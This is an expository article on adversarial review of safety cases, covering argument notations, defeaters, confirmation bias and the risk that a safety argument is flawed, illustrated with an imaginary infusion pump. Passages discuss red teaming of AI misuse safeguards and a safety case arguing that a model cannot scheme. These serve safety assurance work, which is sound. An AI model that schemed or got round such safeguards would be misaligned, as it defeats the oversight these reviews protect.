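# Adversarial Review of Safety Cases

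## Safety cases and the reasons for challenging them

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling and military aircraft, and a regulator or customer reads the case before the system goes into service. In an adversarial review, a reviewer's task is to show that the argument fails, by examining its reasoning and evidence rather than testing the system. Safety engineers have recommended such challenges for at least two decades, chiefly because people who write the safety case for a system they built have a strong incentive to find it safe.

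The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use and environment. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition. A safety case for a medical device on a hospital ward does not cover its use in an ambulance. A safe system may still carry some risk, but under the standard the contractor must reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth, and the remaining risk must be tolerable. Engineers call a similar case for another property, such as security, an assurance case.

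### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that the authors want the reader to accept. Evidence is the tests, analyses and records they offer to support it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part that authors most easily leave unwritten.

The makers of an imaginary infusion pump, a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein, claim that it never delivers more than the set maximum dose. They give two grounds. First, a hardware interlock, a circuit that the pump's software cannot control, cuts power to the motor once the flow sensor registers the maximum. Second, in bench tests, technicians instructed the software to exceed the maximum 500 times and recorded that the motor stopped in time on every run.

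This takes a paragraph in ordinary prose. A full case can be very long, and readers may interpret the same paragraph differently, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. Here is the pump fragment in each notation.

| Part of the pump case | In GSN | In CAE |
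|---|---|---|
| "The pump never delivers more than the set maximum dose" | A goal, in a rectangle at the top | The top claim |
| Argue from the interlock's design and from its behaviour in trials | A strategy, in a parallelogram below the goal | An argument, between the top claim and the subclaims |
| "The interlock cuts the motor at the maximum" and "The interlock in the finished pump works as designed" | Two further goals, in rectangles | Two subclaims |
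| The circuit analysis and the report on the 500 bench runs | Solutions, in circles at the bottom | Evidence, joined to each subclaim through an argument of its own |
| Which pump model, and what "set maximum" means | Context, in a racetrack-shaped bubble | A description that accompanies the claim |

In GSN, arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context (Yuan, Kelly and Xu, 2015, *Computer-assisted safety argument review*). GSN allows a goal to connect directly to a solution. CAE puts an argument between the claim and the evidence, which must explain, for example, why 500 runs on a bench are evidence about a pump on a ward. Omitting this explanation is a fault found in published work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a framework for advanced AI systems that links evidence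 directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between.

Even a complete diagram is seldom a proof. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without guaranteeing it (Hawkins 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby 2020), which proposes a stricter method of writing safety cases, recommends making each step deductive wherever possible, so that the subclaims together entail the claim above them. In the pump example, both subclaims about the interlock could be true and the patient could still receive an overdose if gravity drains the drug bag into the vein while the motor is stopped. To close this gap, the makers need a further claim, that no drug flows unless the motor turns, and evidence for it. Making the step deductive exposes the hidden assumption so that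 others can challenge it.

### Where safety cases are required and who reads them

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Hawkins traces its spread to inquiries into disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Safety Cases* (2021), by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reports that new British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case to win approval. Elsewhere the practice has spread through international standards. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists recommendations in ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62425 for railway electronics and the International Atomic Energy Agency's SSG-23 for radioactive waste.

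Developers of the most capable AI models have only recently taken up safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, complain that much of this AI work treats the case as a justification for release, whereas engineers in other fields begin it at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired.

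The first people to review a safety case are usually the author's colleagues or immediate superiors, who review it early and often because design defects are cheapest to fix then. Yuan and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which the certification authority must accept the case at the end of design, before construction starts, and outside reviewers may examine it again before the system enters service. The Ministry of Defence can also appoint an Independent Safety Auditor, an outside person or team who checks that the contractor has carried out the planned safety work and that its results are valid. The 2023 edition of the ministry's standard requires contractors to give any auditor it appoints reasonable access to the underlying information. The auditor's job is to provide assurance, which can be done well without trying to build the best argument against the system.

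### Leveson's objection and the reply

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her central worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion already reached and overlook evidence against it. In Hawkins's account of the objection, people writing a safety case presume that the system is safe enough and then gather evidence that supports this. The pump's makers, told to show that it never overdoses anyone, run 500 trials of the circuit they designed to prevent overdoses. Nobody has the job of testing the pump with the bag hung high and the motor off. Writing the case late makes matters worse, because by then the money has been spent on the design and the pressure to call it safe is greatest.

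Critics and advocates of safety cases both cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of safety cases feeding a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Hawkins emphasises Haddon-Cave's finding that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave's later view is closer to that of the advocates. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called for safety cases that are "an aid to thinking" and show their workings on the outside, like the Pompidou Centre in Paris. The loss of XV230 shows that a bad safety case can hide a fatal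 hazard, but not whether a different system of regulation would have caught it.

Leveson's charge of bias covers the officials who judge safety cases as well as the people who write them, and practitioners have disputed it. She suggested that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be playing an adversarial role. Rae and Ladkin (2014) discussed this on the System Safety mailing list, where Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was so strong, it did not equally affect the designated engineering representatives who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator. In another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor reported knowing companies that put the same case for the same equipment through both civil aviation certification and a safety-case regime, and reported seeing no systematic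 bias among the assessors. This is one professional's impression, and people are poor at noticing a bias they share.

Habli and colleagues, whose university produced GSN and who might be expected to defend safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, though they dismiss the complaint that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. They also find very little systematic research on whether safety cases improve safety at all, or do so better than rival methods such as detailed prescriptive rules. The confirmation bias objection therefore has a plausible mechanism and a notorious example to support it, but no measurement of how often the bias leads anyone to approve an unsafe system.

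Most advocates have conceded the danger and proposed a remedy: try to refute the case on purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby think competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but such reviewers tend to appear only now and then, and mostly towards the end. They want authors to search throughout for defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt some part of the case, and to consider even a full case for the opposite conclusion. They also want a stricter test of evidence. It is not enough that a result fits the claim. The result must be less likely if the claim is false. One measure they recommend, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, takes the probability *p* of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and the probability *q* of seeing it if the claim is false, and divides their difference by their sum:

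$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Strong evidence gives a value well above zero, useless evidence a value near zero, and evidence against the claim a negative one.

Suppose the technicians in the pump's 500 clean runs read the delivered dose off the pump's own flow sensor, which also triggers the interlock. If that sensor reads low, the pump overdoses patients and still produces 500 clean runs. The record is the same whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the measure is close to 0. If the technicians had instead weighed the fluid that came out, they would almost certainly have detected a faulty sensor. If a safe pump is sure to pass this test and an unsafe one has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the measure is 0.9 divided by 1.1, or about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally advise putting numbers on such judgements, and are content with "low", "medium"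 and "high". The exercise is useful because assessors have to ask what an unsafe pump would have done in the same test.

Hawkins goes further by having the developers challenge their own argument. After adding each layer, they list the significant ways it could be wrong and deal with them before going on. He works through an insulin pump case that begins with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. In looking for challenges, the developers find a record of allergic reactions to the materials of earlier pumps, so they add a fourth hazard. Hawkins devised the example himself, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test whether developers working to a deadline would find such a record. He keeps a separate independent review for what developers overlook, especially unstated assumptions and contrary evidence from elsewhere.

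Clause 9.5.6 of the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 (Issue 3, December 2004), quoted by Yuan and colleagues, states that throughout a system's life the evidence and arguments in its safety case "should be challenged in an attempt to refute them". The clause introduces the term counter-evidence for anything that could undermine a previously accepted argument. Good safety management includes searching for, recording, analysing and acting on counter-evidence, and the safety case should document that work.

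This clause was probably advice, though people often cite it as a requirement. The standard had a binding part and a guidance part, and a heading in capitals marked the Ministry of Defence's 2004 guidance as not mandatory. Clause 9.5.6 uses "should", whereas the binding part, at least in the 2007 issue, uses "shall" or "must" for obligations. The nearest binding duty in 2007 is narrower. Contractors must record data from the system in use and, if the data may refute the safety case, investigate and put things right. They can meet that duty without searching for evidence against the safety case, whereas the 2004 wording calls for a search.

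### Testing, cooperative review and adversarial review

Testing the system means running it and watching what it does. Someone testing the pump might repeat the bench runs with a thicker drug or a failing battery. Tests are indispensable and can reveal faults, but they cannot prove that none remain, a point Yuan and colleagues take from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Testing also does not examine the argument, so a tester can add a thousand runs to the pump's record without asking whether bench runs were the right evidence.

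In a cooperative review, a reader helps the authors improve the case and has no duty to argue against it. A cooperative reader of the pump case might notice that the test report omits the software version, or ask for a clearer definition of "set maximum". In an adversarial review, a proposer presents and defends the case, and a challenger has the task of refuting it. The pump's challenger asks how the technicians measured the dose, learns about the flow sensor, and argues that the 500 runs do not support the claim. The challenger wins this point without examining a pump, and the pump may still be safe. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) includes a contributor's warning that a system can operate safely even though the argument for its safety has many flaws.

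Real reviews are rarely purely adversarial or purely cooperative. Yuan and colleagues describe an assessor who attacks the argument to expose its weaknesses, but they say the purpose of the exercise is for the two parties to reach agreement. A cooperative reader could have spotted the flow sensor, and a designated opponent could have missed it, or spent the afternoon on typing errors and left a record of vigorous challenge without examining the claim any further. Appointing an opponent takes time and money and uses up some goodwill, so it matters whether an opponent finds doubts that a cooperative reader misses, and how anyone can tell a serious attempt at refutation from a show of one.

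## Attacking the argument and attacking the system

An appointed opponent is usually called a "red team", which covers two different jobs. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, defines the term broadly enough in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) to include both playing the enemy and arguing against a proposal as devil's advocate. A former member of US Central Command's red team, writing in War on the Rocks, recalls the team's work in 2012 and 2013 as "an internal audit of thought" that looked for faulty logic in war plans.

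Among AI developers, "red teaming" mostly means testing. Its working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a red team spent months on its product even if nobody has tried to refute its safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues want outsiders, whom they call "safety-case red-teamers", to attempt that refutation.

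### Two teams and one pump

Suppose the makers of the infusion pump hire a team of each kind.

| | System red team | Argument red team |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | A pump, drug bags, a power supply, perhaps the circuit diagram | The safety case, the circuit analysis, the report on the 500 bench runs |
| What it does | Runs the pump in awkward conditions until it overdoses | Examines each step of the reasoning and asks how it could fail |
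| What counts as a finding | An overdose that someone else can reproduce | A defeater, such as "the bench tests never covered a low battery" or "'maximum dose' is undefined for children" |
| Who must respond | The engineers who design the pump | The people who wrote and signed the claim |
| What changes | The design, followed by new tests | The claim, the reasoning or the evidence, and sometimes the design |

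A tester who runs the battery down, weighs the fluid and finds more than the set maximum has disproved the claim that the pump never exceeds that maximum. A challenger who reads that the technicians ran every trial on mains power has only removed some of the support for the claim, because the pump may still behave perfectly on a low battery. Its makers might even answer the challenge without running new tests, by pointing to a page of the circuit analysis that covers low voltage.

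The question about children concerns the meaning of "maximum dose". The makers may have meant whatever figure the nurse enters, with no limit for the patient's weight. The pump could then stay within that maximum and still kill a child, and a tester who checks it against the set maximum would record a pass. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same kind of objection to a real AI case, that the developer never defined the "severe harm" its model supposedly could not cause.

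Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of such flaws. One is equivocation, where a word such as "uplift" (the extra help an AI system gives an attacker) has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down. Another is circularity. In their example, a developer cites an evaluation to show that AI systems lack some ability, but its designers had assumed that AI systems lack it. Running the evaluation more times would not expose that mistake.

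Testers depend on someone acting on their reports. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on the older practice of hiring people to break into computer networks, in which the red team stays within agreed bounds and the host organisation tells it what happens to its findings. According to the paper, AI red teaming has not yet shown the same commitment. People who challenge the argument are even easier to ignore, because their objections can sit unanswered in a file, whereas a pump that overdoses in bench tests will keep doing so until someone repairs it.

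A complete response often involves both columns of the table. Engineers who discover the low-battery overdose will fix the circuit, but they also have a signed safety case that contains a false claim. Unless someone works out which step in the argument allowed it, the same reasoning will go into the case for the next model. Testers can also use the challenger's objection about the battery to choose their next tests. If the pump fails those tests, the makers change it. If they cannot run the tests, they can restrict the claim to mains power or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

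### Four combinations

Here, an argument is sound if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as claimed, and a pump is safe if its real rate of overdoses is tolerable. An argument can be sound though the pump is unsafe, or unsound though the pump is safe, and the two teams differ in how well they detect each mismatch.

When the argument is flawed but the pump is safe, only the challenger can find the flaw. Testers may run the pump on a dying battery for a month and see it stop on time. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State is probably a real example. Its safety report relied partly on astronomy: cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and the stars have survived. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weak evidence that such collisions are harmless.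 No measurement on the machine would have exposed this gap in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) note in *Probing the Improbable* that by 2005 the collider had run for five years on the flawed report. The corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound of two in a billion.

If the argument is flawed and the pump is dangerous, both teams have a chance of finding the problem. The tester has to find the condition under which the pump fails, while the challenger only has to notice that nobody examined that condition. But the challenger cannot tell how much the omission matters until someone runs the pump. Barrett and colleagues cite a practitioner's report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A person involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish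 to confirm that the system was safe.

Testers who check a product only against its specification can miss this combination. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) claim that accidents in modern aircraft have all come from the early steps where engineers decide what could go wrong and what the requirements should be, and none from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Their leading example is the 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A tester looking for departures from the requirements could have missed the fault because it was in the requirements themselves.

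A sound deductive argument can't conclude that a dangerous pump is safe, but most safety arguments are inductive. If good evidence makes it 99% likely that a pump design is safe, about one design in a hundred with evidence that good will be dangerous. The challenger can find no flaw in the argument for that design, only the 1% chance of danger that its authors have already admitted. Only further testing, or reports from hospitals, can reveal the danger.

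If the argument is sound and the pump is safe, neither team should find anything serious. But two ineffective teams would also report nothing serious if the pump were dangerous. Nobody knows beforehand which case they are in, so a decision-maker has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed.

### How a flawed argument can dominate the risk

Ord and colleagues give a formula for making that allowance. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance if its own argument is right. The argument is either sound or flawed and cannot be both, so harm can come about in only two ways. Multiply the chance of each state of the argument by the chance of harm in that state, and add the results:

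$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose the pump's makers calculate that the chance of a fatal overdose over a pump's working life is one in a million. Give their argument a 1% chance of being flawed, and suppose that if it is flawed the chance of a death is one in a thousand. Then

$$0.000001 \times 0.99 \;+\; 0.001 \times 0.01 \;\approx\; 0.000011$$

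or about eleven in a million, eleven times the figure in the safety case. Ten of those eleven parts come from the second term. If the makers redesign the interlock and cut the claimed risk to one in ten million, the total barely moves, from about 11 to about 10.1 in a million. If reviewers find and repair enough flaws to bring the chance of a flawed argument down to 0.1%, the total falls to about 2.

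The effect is large only where the claimed risk is very small. Ord and colleagues observe that the same correction might turn a moderate risk of 10% into 10.001%. At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's spoken estimate that the risk of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than one in 10<sup>40</sup>. The first term is then practically zero, so the risk comes almost entirely from the chance that the physics or the arithmetic is wrong.

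The formula's inputs are much less certain than the formula itself. Ord and colleagues base their estimate of the chance of a flaw partly on retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but under one statistical model it would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also look at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in perhaps 1% to 2% of drug administrations, and conclude that one error in a thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. It is unclear how well either rate applies to safety cases.

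Longer arguments are more likely to contain a flaw. The collider's strange-matter analysis needed about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. In a similar calculation on a fragment of an AI safety case with only seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and must all hold, so alternative lines of support would lower the confidence required. Even so, 1% seems too low an estimate of the chance that a complete safety case contains a flaw.

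The chance of harm given a flawed argument is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that they have very little idea what value to give it for the collider. The pump example shows how much the result depends on this value. This table keeps the claimed risk at one in a million and varies the other two inputs. Each entry is the resulting chance of a death, in millionths.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Harm if flawed: 1 in 100,000 | Harm if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Harm if flawed: 1 in 10 |
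|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 101 | 10,001 |

Two honest assessors could give estimates at opposite corners of the table. "Flawed" must also mean the same thing in both the probability that the argument is flawed and the probability of harm if it is. Counting every missing reference as a flaw makes flaws common and mostly harmless, while counting only mistakes that hide a lethal fault makes them rare and very dangerous. Combining the low probability from each definition gives a small but meaningless answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses AI risk alongside the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, defends using rough probabilities anyway, on the grounds that risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed expert judgements and must still decide.

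One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but point out that when the claimed risk is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. A second objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two worries cancel. This answer works for pencils but helps less with a new kind of system, where people disagree about whether the mechanism is plausible.

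Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments as one remedy. If the pump's makers have two arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. That figure doesn't hold if both arguments rely on the same flow sensor. The other remedy is to set a red team of devil's advocates, who try to demonstrate a risk, against a blue team that tries to assess it objectively, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. Ord and colleagues suggest that such methods could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, but they don't measure the reduction.

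### Red-team results as evidence

System red teaming supplies evidence, the lowest level of a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) places it alongside evaluations and independent audits in the part of the case about a general-purpose AI model. Separate parts cover the ethics of using the model and the safety of the larger system around it. The red team's report therefore supports only one part of the case, and reasoning is still needed to connect the report to that part.

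*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help an inexperienced person cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. The method builds on the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the danger. Red-team members then try to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each person gets fulfilled against the time spent. A mathematical model combines these results with expert estimates of how long real misusers would persist to estimate the risk.

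The figure supports the developer's claim only if the test was at least as hard on the safeguards as real misusers would be. Clymer and colleagues therefore make this a claim in its own right and divide it into further claims:

- the requests represent what misusers would ask for;
- the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for the ones in service;
- the red-team members are on average more competent than individual novice misusers, with competitive resources and good incentives;
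- the model behaves in the test as it will in use.

An argument challenger can question each of these claims without repeating the test. For the claim about the red team, Clymer and colleagues would offer evidence that the developer hires contractors for their technical record, pays them large sums for success, and gives them at least the information and resources that a novice would have. None of the contractors holds shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer not to delay the release. Much of the support elsewhere in the case is "expert assessment", which a challenger could reasonably ask to see. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that combining many cautious assumptions would lead to false alarms.

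### "The red team found nothing"

An overdose that anyone can reproduce is evidence against the pump's safety, whatever the tester's skill, effort or pay. Those things matter when a red team finds no overdose, because that result supports the pump's safety only to the extent that the team would have caused an overdose if the pump could produce one.

The challenger would first ask how much effort went into the testing. Two testers who spent an afternoon on the pump may report their result in the same words as six who spent three months. The number of attempts matters most when the feared event is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how quickly a clean result on a fixed set of trials loses its value as the harm becomes less common. Motivation matters too. Clymer and colleagues worry that red-team members will get bored and stop looking for new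 approaches, so they would drop the weakest performers and pay the rest a bonus for raising the measured risk.

A red team's skills have to match the danger named in the claim. Electrical engineers may know every way to disturb the interlock but not know that nurses on a busy ward silence alarms and swap bags without resetting the pump. Clymer and colleagues first claim that novices pursuing one route to harm are the only source of risk above the threshold, then compare their red team with novices. A challenger who doubts the first claim is objecting that the developer tested against the wrong people, not that the red team was incompetent.

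The meaning of a test report depends on what the testers had access to. Testers with the circuit diagram, spare boards and permission to open the case can look for faults that testers with a sealed pump could find only by luck. For AI systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which the red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools all significantly influenced the outcome. So two teams can examine the same model and accurately report different results.

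Realism is how closely the test matches real use. The pump's technicians used a bench, mains power and probably a fresh bag. In the hypothetical AI case, the developer updates the safeguards more often during the test than it would afterwards, which alone makes them look stronger. Clymer and colleagues treat this difference as harmless because experts judge that a novice would gain little from the extra time between updates. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how people behave, which the red team's results cannot confirm.

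Reporting a number instead of "nothing" leaves the same questions open. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the conditions under which such a rate measures a system's safety, and quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. A developer who puts a 2% attack success rate into a safety case still has to explain which attempts were counted, who made them, and why people outside the test would do no better.

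## How doubts are recorded and resolved

A challenger who doubts the pump's 500 clean runs can raise the point in a meeting, be told that someone will look into it, and never hear about it again. Safety engineers have therefore developed ways to record a doubt in the safety case itself, beside the claim or evidence it concerns, so that the case stays unfinished until someone addresses it. They call such a doubt a defeater, a term from philosophers who study arguments that new information can overturn.

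### Three kinds of defeater

In a safety case argument, the claim usually follows from the evidence unless one of an open-ended list of exceptions holds. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) sort these exceptions, called defeaters, into three kinds. A rebutting defeater is information that contradicts the claim. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is wrong. An undercutting defeater is a condition under which the claim could be false even if the evidence is right.

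A safety case might include the step from "the motor stopped in time on all 500 bench runs" to "the pump never delivers more than the set maximum dose".

| Kind | What the challenger disputes | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Hospital records show that a patient received 12 millilitres from a pump with its maximum set at 10 | An inquiry into the incident, and probably a repair |
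| Undermining | The evidence | The technicians read the dose off the pump's own flow sensor, so they could not tell whether the motor stopped in time | New runs in which they weigh the fluid |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Every run used mains power, and a pump on a ward may be running on a dying battery | A circuit analysis, low-battery runs, or a narrower claim |

If the hospital records are right, the claim is false. The other two objections could both be correct even if the pump never overdoses anyone. This difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to take the pump off the wards immediately, but less when judging the argument, where Goodenough and colleagues only want to know whether any reason for doubt remains.

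A doubt can change kind if the makers reword their evidence. For example, "The motor stopped whenever the sensor registered the maximum" stays true even if the sensor reads low, so a doubt about the sensor no longer undermines the evidence but undercuts the step from the evidence to the claim. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method, reduces this confusion by having authors write two claims for each item of evidence, one stating what they measured and the other what the measurement shows.

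### From a vague doubt to a settled one

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer with only a suspicion may attach a note such as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of the diagram (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*). Someone must later either dismiss the note or sharpen it into a specific defeater. They investigate the defeater in a subcase, which is a small assurance case of its own. The pump's reviewer might start with "these results look too clean" and, after reading the test procedure, arrive at "the trials could not have detected a flow sensor that reads low".

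Here the test procedure and the circuit diagram show that the reviewer is right, so the defeater is sustained. The makers must change the safety case, and they must also change the pump if weighing the fluid reveals overdoses. They can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that later readers may struggle with such a comment, since it concerns an argument that no longer exists. They suggest the makers could instead rewrite the subcase to explain why the objection fails against the new version.

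The makers can also refute a defeater by showing that it is false. Suppose the reviewer writes that the interlock fails on a low battery. The circuit analysis shows that the interlock's relay needs power to stay closed, so a falling voltage opens it and stops the motor. The defeater then no longer affects the case, but it stays on file for any later reviewer who has the same doubt.

Sometimes the makers can neither act on a doubt nor refute it. A static analyser, which checks software without running it, may be unable to tell whether some warnings about the pump's code are false alarms. An engineer then has to judge each warning by hand and may get one wrong. The makers can accept this as a residual doubt, but *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires them to show that the chance of having wrongly accepted it, combined with its worst consequence, falls below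 a threshold of concern.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort these remaining risks into four levels:

- **Significant:** a single doubt above the threshold, which the makers may not accept and must remove or reduce.
- **Minor:** a single doubt below the threshold, of a sort that could add up.
- **Manageable:** a class of minor doubts whose combined risk stays below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** doubts of a trivial sort, such as warnings about coding style, which stay below the threshold even in large numbers.

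Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones are allowed to remain at the final assessment. By one account, ten warnings that an engineer has judged by hand might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be. How serious a doubt is rated depends heavily on where the threshold lies, and makers who choose the threshold themselves have a reason to set it high.

### How one open doubt reaches the top claim

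Assurance 2.0 gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on several subclaims is true only if all of them are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it targets and every claim above it unsupported. In the pump case, the reviewer's note about the sensor leaves "the interlock in the finished pump works as designed" unsupported, and therefore also "the pump never delivers more than the set maximum dose". The circuit analysis is unaffected, but it is not enough on its own to support the top claim.

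A vague doubt that nobody has investigated blocks a claim just as a sustained defeater does. The makers must look at the defeater itself to find out which one they have, because they need to repair the argument if the defeater has been sustained and complete the investigation if its subcase is unfinished.

The top claim becomes unsupported instead of false because the failure of an argument doesn't prove its conclusion wrong. Even if a pump never delivers an overdose when its interlock works and no drug flows past a stopped motor, a pump with a broken interlock won't necessarily deliver one, because its software might always stop the motor in time. Inferring that it will is a fallacy called "denying the antecedent".

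Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they question something without asserting its exact opposite. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it targets, so deciding whether one is true also decides the other.

| Status of the defeater | Effect of an exploratory defeater on its target | Effect of an exact defeater on its target |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unsupported | False |
| Unsupported, or not yet investigated | Unsupported | Unsupported |
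| False | Keeps the value the rest of the case gives it | True |

A defeater is itself a claim, so a reviewer can attach another defeater to it. The makers could answer "the interlock fails on a low battery" with the second-level defeater "the interlock does not fail on a low battery", supported by the circuit analysis. This is an exact defeater, so if it is true, the first one is false and the pump's claims are restored. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against a chain in which one side asserts a claim, the other denies it and the first denies the denial, because nobody has added anything. The makers' reply avoids this by adding a new fact about the relay.

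Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, an exploratory second-level defeater can only make a first-level defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim it challenges. The makers therefore have to show that the original doubt is false, not merely questionable. Bloomfield and colleagues are less strict in their prose, where they describe a first-level defeater as refuted once a second-level one has a good subcase.

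A worked example about a newly installed electric light shows how demanding it is to resolve a doubt. The electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A defeater records the doubt that this argument covers only the present, and that any of the three might soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-life LED, which resolves the doubt about the bulb. Nobody has examined whether the switch or the wiring might soon fail, so the defeater and the claim that the light is OK both remain unsupported. The sensible response is to add a section on future failure to the case.

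These rules make it very easy to challenge a case. One sentence from a reviewer can hold up a case that took a year to write, and its makers cannot resolve the doubt by pointing to the strength of everything else. This helps prevent complacency, but it also lets a careless or hostile reviewer obstruct the case. If a doubt is counted as residual, the assessment treats it as false, and it no longer affects the claims above it. The written justification for accepting the doubt is therefore important, but the rules don't evaluate it. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that doubt might reasonably spread downwards as well as upwards, because a mistake near the top could mean that everything below supports the wrong claim. They chose upward propagation to direct attention to the parts most likely to need work.

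GSN has a similar device, called its dialectic extension. A reviewer draws an arrow, called a challenge, that points at a box or at another arrow. Pointing at an arrow suits undercutting defeaters. A reviewer of the pump could aim the low-battery objection at the arrow joining "the interlock in the finished pump works as designed" to the report on the 500 runs, without disputing the claim or the report. A large X marks a goal or link that the challenge has refuted. The GSN standard has no "unsupported" value and no rules for how far the damage spreads. Experts have to judge that, though according to the standard the authors are more likely to restructure the argument at that point. Authors also decide whether to keep old challenges in the finished diagram. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer their own balance of usefulness and rigour. GSN's version is less work to use, but two teams could mark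 the same challenge and disagree about whether the top claim still holds.

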